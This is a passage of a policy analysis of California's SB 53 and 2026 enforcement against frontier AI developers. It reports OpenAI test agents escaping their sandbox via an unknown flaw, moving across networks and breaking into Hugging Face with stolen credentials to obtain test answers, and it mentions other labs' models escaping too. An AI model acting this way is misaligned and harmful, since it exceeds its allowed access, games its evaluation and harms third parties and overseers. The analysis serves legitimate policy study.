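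Other AI companies didn't shun OpenAI either. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others urged the US government not to ban models with downloadable weights. OpenAI signed the letter after it was published. Much of the industry seemed more worried about new regulation than about doing business with OpenAI.

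*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the injured company, Hugging Face, asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the models had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The computing power would be worth 100 times California's maximum penalty, but an event study would count it as compensation, not as a reputational loss.

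OpenAI's revenue held at an annual rate of about $50 billion for two months through November, with no sign that customers left in large numbers. Some may have left or delayed purchases, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, so OpenAI's growth could have paused without the incident. We can't tell from total revenue how much OpenAI would have earned if its models had stayed inside their test.

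An event study of an incident at OpenAI would have to use the shares of another company, such as Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in 2025. Suppose OpenAI was worth $800 billion and the incident cut this by 5%. Microsoft's stake would lose about $11 billion, or less than 0.4% of Microsoft's value if Microsoft was worth $3 trillion. Microsoft's shares often move more than that on an ordinary day, so the study could easily miss a $40 billion loss at OpenAI.

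It would also be hard to choose the date. Hugging Face reported the break-in first, and OpenAI said the following week, on 21 July, that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) reported more details on 6 August. A researcher could add up the abnormal returns on all these dates, as Karpoff and colleagues did for accounting fraud, but each added date would bring in more unrelated news.

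Even a precise result would be difficult to interpret. The incident showed that OpenAI had lost control of its models, but also that they could find and use a previously unknown security flaw. Some investors may have valued the company more highly because of that ability. If their optimism cancelled out others' concern, the share price would hold steady despite a reputational loss. A fall could also reflect expected lawsuits or stricter regulation, and researchers would have to estimate the effects of both before attributing any of the fall to reputational loss.

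Customer records would be better evidence. With access to them, researchers could check whether businesses that used both OpenAI and a rival before July moved work to the rival afterwards, and whether those with the most sensitive data moved first. That would show how customers respond to a public loss of control. It would be much less useful for predicting their response to a skipped test that hurt nobody, because the July incident had an identifiable victim and weeks of news coverage.

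## What developers and regulators have done since January 2026

By 5 December 2026, California had announced no penalties and filed no lawsuits under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws. Developers' duties under the New York and Illinois laws haven't started, so California's first eleven months are the only record of how developers behave under a state testing law.

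This record can't show how much the penalties deter, because SB 53 took effect for every large frontier developer on the same day, leaving no comparison group. A developer that followed its framework in 2026 may have feared the penalty, or it may have been keeping to old habits, avoiding bad publicity or complying with EU law. The record also omits every breach that nobody outside the company discovered.

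Apart from the export order in June, these were the main official actions over the safety of frontier models:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 15 state attorneys general | Wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in |
| August | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation of the break-in |
| 24 August | EU AI Office | Sent its first requests for information to AI developers |
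| 29 September | California's attorney general | Served a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, on OpenAI |
| October | Federal Trade Commission | Confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

None of these actions had led to a fine by 5 December.

### What developers published

SB 53 made large developers publish frontier AI frameworks, but most would probably have published something similar anyway. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already promised to publish safety frameworks. The clearest change since then is that some developers now have a second document for their legal duties. Anthropic published one in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

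OpenAI uses this document both as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary required by the EU's code of practice. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so the new laws may have led the company to add one. EU law probably had more influence than SB 53, because companies that sign the EU code must assess the same four risks, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation.

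Developers also weakened some of their promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a review of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. SB 53 did not prevent this because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks. It may even have encouraged developers to promise less, since they can be penalized for breaking a promise. Competition is at least as good an explanation, and Anthropic gave it as the reason when it dropped its pledge in February.

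No published study yet measures how fully developers comply with SB 53. Such a study would be difficult because California hasn't settled what full compliance means. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still treats how detailed a framework must be as a choice for the state. The report supports SB 53's approach of trusting companies to manage risks and then checking their claims, but recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

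### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to add safeguards at this rating against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them.

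OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its own wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

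Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which contains several phrases that would make a violation harder to prove. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. A company that had learned to promise less to avoid penalties would probably write this way, but a company with no fear of penalties might too, because researchers don't know how to measure loss of control very well.

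The second accusation, in September, was that OpenAI had broken the new framework at least three times. The framework describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did assess the models under its Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk.

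OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53, and pointed to its published frameworks and system cards (the safety reports it releases with its models). The attorney general has not announced a finding on either accusation.

The complaint about missing tiers is weaker than it first appears, because OpenAI could have assigned the tiers and kept them private. In the framework, OpenAI promises to review the tiers when it decides whether a risk is acceptable and to publish "details" of its assessments, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers.

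The lack of a published assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be. If it did so for the three releases, SB 53 required it to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its framework. OpenAI could answer that other findings in its system cards covered the same risk.

If a court found one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier for the three risks that have tiers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $9 million, which OpenAI earns in about an hour and a half. Publishing the tiers would probably cost far less than even $1 million, though a high tier might also require the company to add safeguards. If OpenAI did break the law, its lawyers may have misread the duty, or it may have thought a lawsuit was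 unlikely. A court ruling on what developers must publish would help with both problems, but a higher cap would not clarify the duty.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, which can take many steps without human help, in a closed environment (a sandbox) meant to keep them off the internet.

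The sandbox was connected to a service that fetched software packages from outside. KQED reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to escape the sandbox. They then moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They got into Hugging Face's systems partly with stolen login details.

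Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. California said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law does require developers to report some cases of a model deceiving them even when nobody is hurt, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

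This exclusion may be narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. But to use the clause, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

No penalty, however large, can punish a company for failing to file a report that the law doesn't require. OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but had no duty to report it under the other law. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the first year, and it suggests that the definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the size of the fine. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI might have told European officials anyway. It also contacted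 American law enforcement, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

Companies also disclosed incidents that California didn't require them to report. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, it announced that another unreleased model had escaped from a sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Fear of an SB 53 penalty can't explain these announcements. The companies may have wanted to appear open while public attention was intense, or expected the news to come out anyway. These motives might not last once the attention faded.

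### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. The company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models couldn't get around a developer's own controls.

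According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. These amendments would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but none of the changes Constantin describes would raise the $1 million penalty cap.

OpenAI had good reasons to make this request even if the existing penalty didn't worry it. It was already under investigation, so a duty to monitor its tests would add little pressure, and its rivals would have to monitor theirs too. The request fits the earlier argument that developers may welcome a rule that binds everyone.

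Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. Pho reports that by September, Wiener thought Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Officials outside California reacted to the break-in before any court case began. In a letter on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. Fifteen states joined the effort, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

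By late September, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law, according to the attorney general's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

California accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards and of misleading customers and the public about its precautions. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. The suit also covers attacks discovered later, including those on a foreign government's health database and on OpenAI's own systems. California Attorney General Bonta argues in *It's the Golden State, not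 the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to abate the danger, change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, but neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, but any penalty on that claim would come from the unfair competition law.

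California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 would penalize that failure only if it also broke OpenAI's frontier AI framework, which mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. The framework covers models inside the company only "in some cases", when they might get around human oversight. OpenAI does list sandboxes with restricted internet access among its security measures, so California might have argued that OpenAI broke this promise by using a sandbox with an exploitable flaw. OpenAI could have replied that it did use a sandbox, and that a security failure is not a broken promise.

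Which laws a state sues under matters for deterrence. A developer that considers only SB 53 might expect to lose at most $1 million from a serious safety failure, but the OpenAI suit shows that a state may seek much more under other laws. The suit is a weaker warning against skipping a test, because California acted only after a real attack with an identifiable victim.

### The incidents that OpenAI did not publish

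According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That is fewer than a quarter of the incidents it admitted to, if both counts cover the same kind of incident, but they may use different definitions.

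Judging the law by the number of published incidents could therefore be misleading. If the number fell next year, developers might have become more careful or just published less. A rise would also be ambiguous, because a company that monitors its agents better will find more incidents. The Illinois audits may not resolve this either, since they may omit incidents that developers had no duty to report.

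California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding information. The company allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, according to the complaint as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

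If they are true, they suggest that sanctions are less likely, because the company holds most of the evidence the state would need. SB 53 contains no penalty for an incomplete answer to the attorney general, whereas the EU AI Act makes incomplete answers punishable. Under SB 53, a developer that expected the missing documents to reveal several violations might prefer a long dispute over subpoenas to a quick case on the facts.

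OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, the independent reports on the incident, stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying agents that act against instructions. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

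METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or try to restrain those models with written instructions. This gives some support to the claim that the problem is common, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

OpenAI's improvements after July are also weak evidence of SB 53's effect. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm that they blamed on its chatbot. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Bonta also obtained concessions to ensure that it would prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Any of these pressures could have affected OpenAI more than a $1 million penalty.

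### The EU's first requests for information

The EU may eventually provide better evidence about fines, because its duties began a year before the Commission could punish violations. In March 2026, during that year, an official at the AI Office said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The missing information included summaries of training data that the Act already required, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). This suggests that a legal duty without a fine wasn't enough for some of the largest companies, although one official's remark is weak evidence.

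The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could raise the chance of discovering a breach.

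The Commission hasn't named the companies that received requests. It left out some developers because it had recently been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company's absence from the list would therefore not mean it had satisfied the regulator. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

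The office's small staff may limit how closely it can check companies. Before it gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is little more than one for each company that received a request. They could probably notice a missing document, but seriously evaluating even a few frontier models would take much of their time.

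If large providers gave fuller answers in September than in March, the threat of a fine would be one plausible reason. Another would be the Hugging Face attack, which came just before the requests and made it much harder for developers to refuse questions about security. Comparing answers about security with answers about copyright, which the attack did not involve, could help separate the two explanations. A similar improvement in both would point towards the new enforcement powers. Only the Commission could make this comparison now, because the answers are not public.

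### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had begun the investigation in the summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, so the investigation doesn't depend on the state testing laws.

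Anthropic said the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Design changes could cost far more than a $1 million penalty. But Anthropic's statement about what might happen is not evidence that it has already become more careful.
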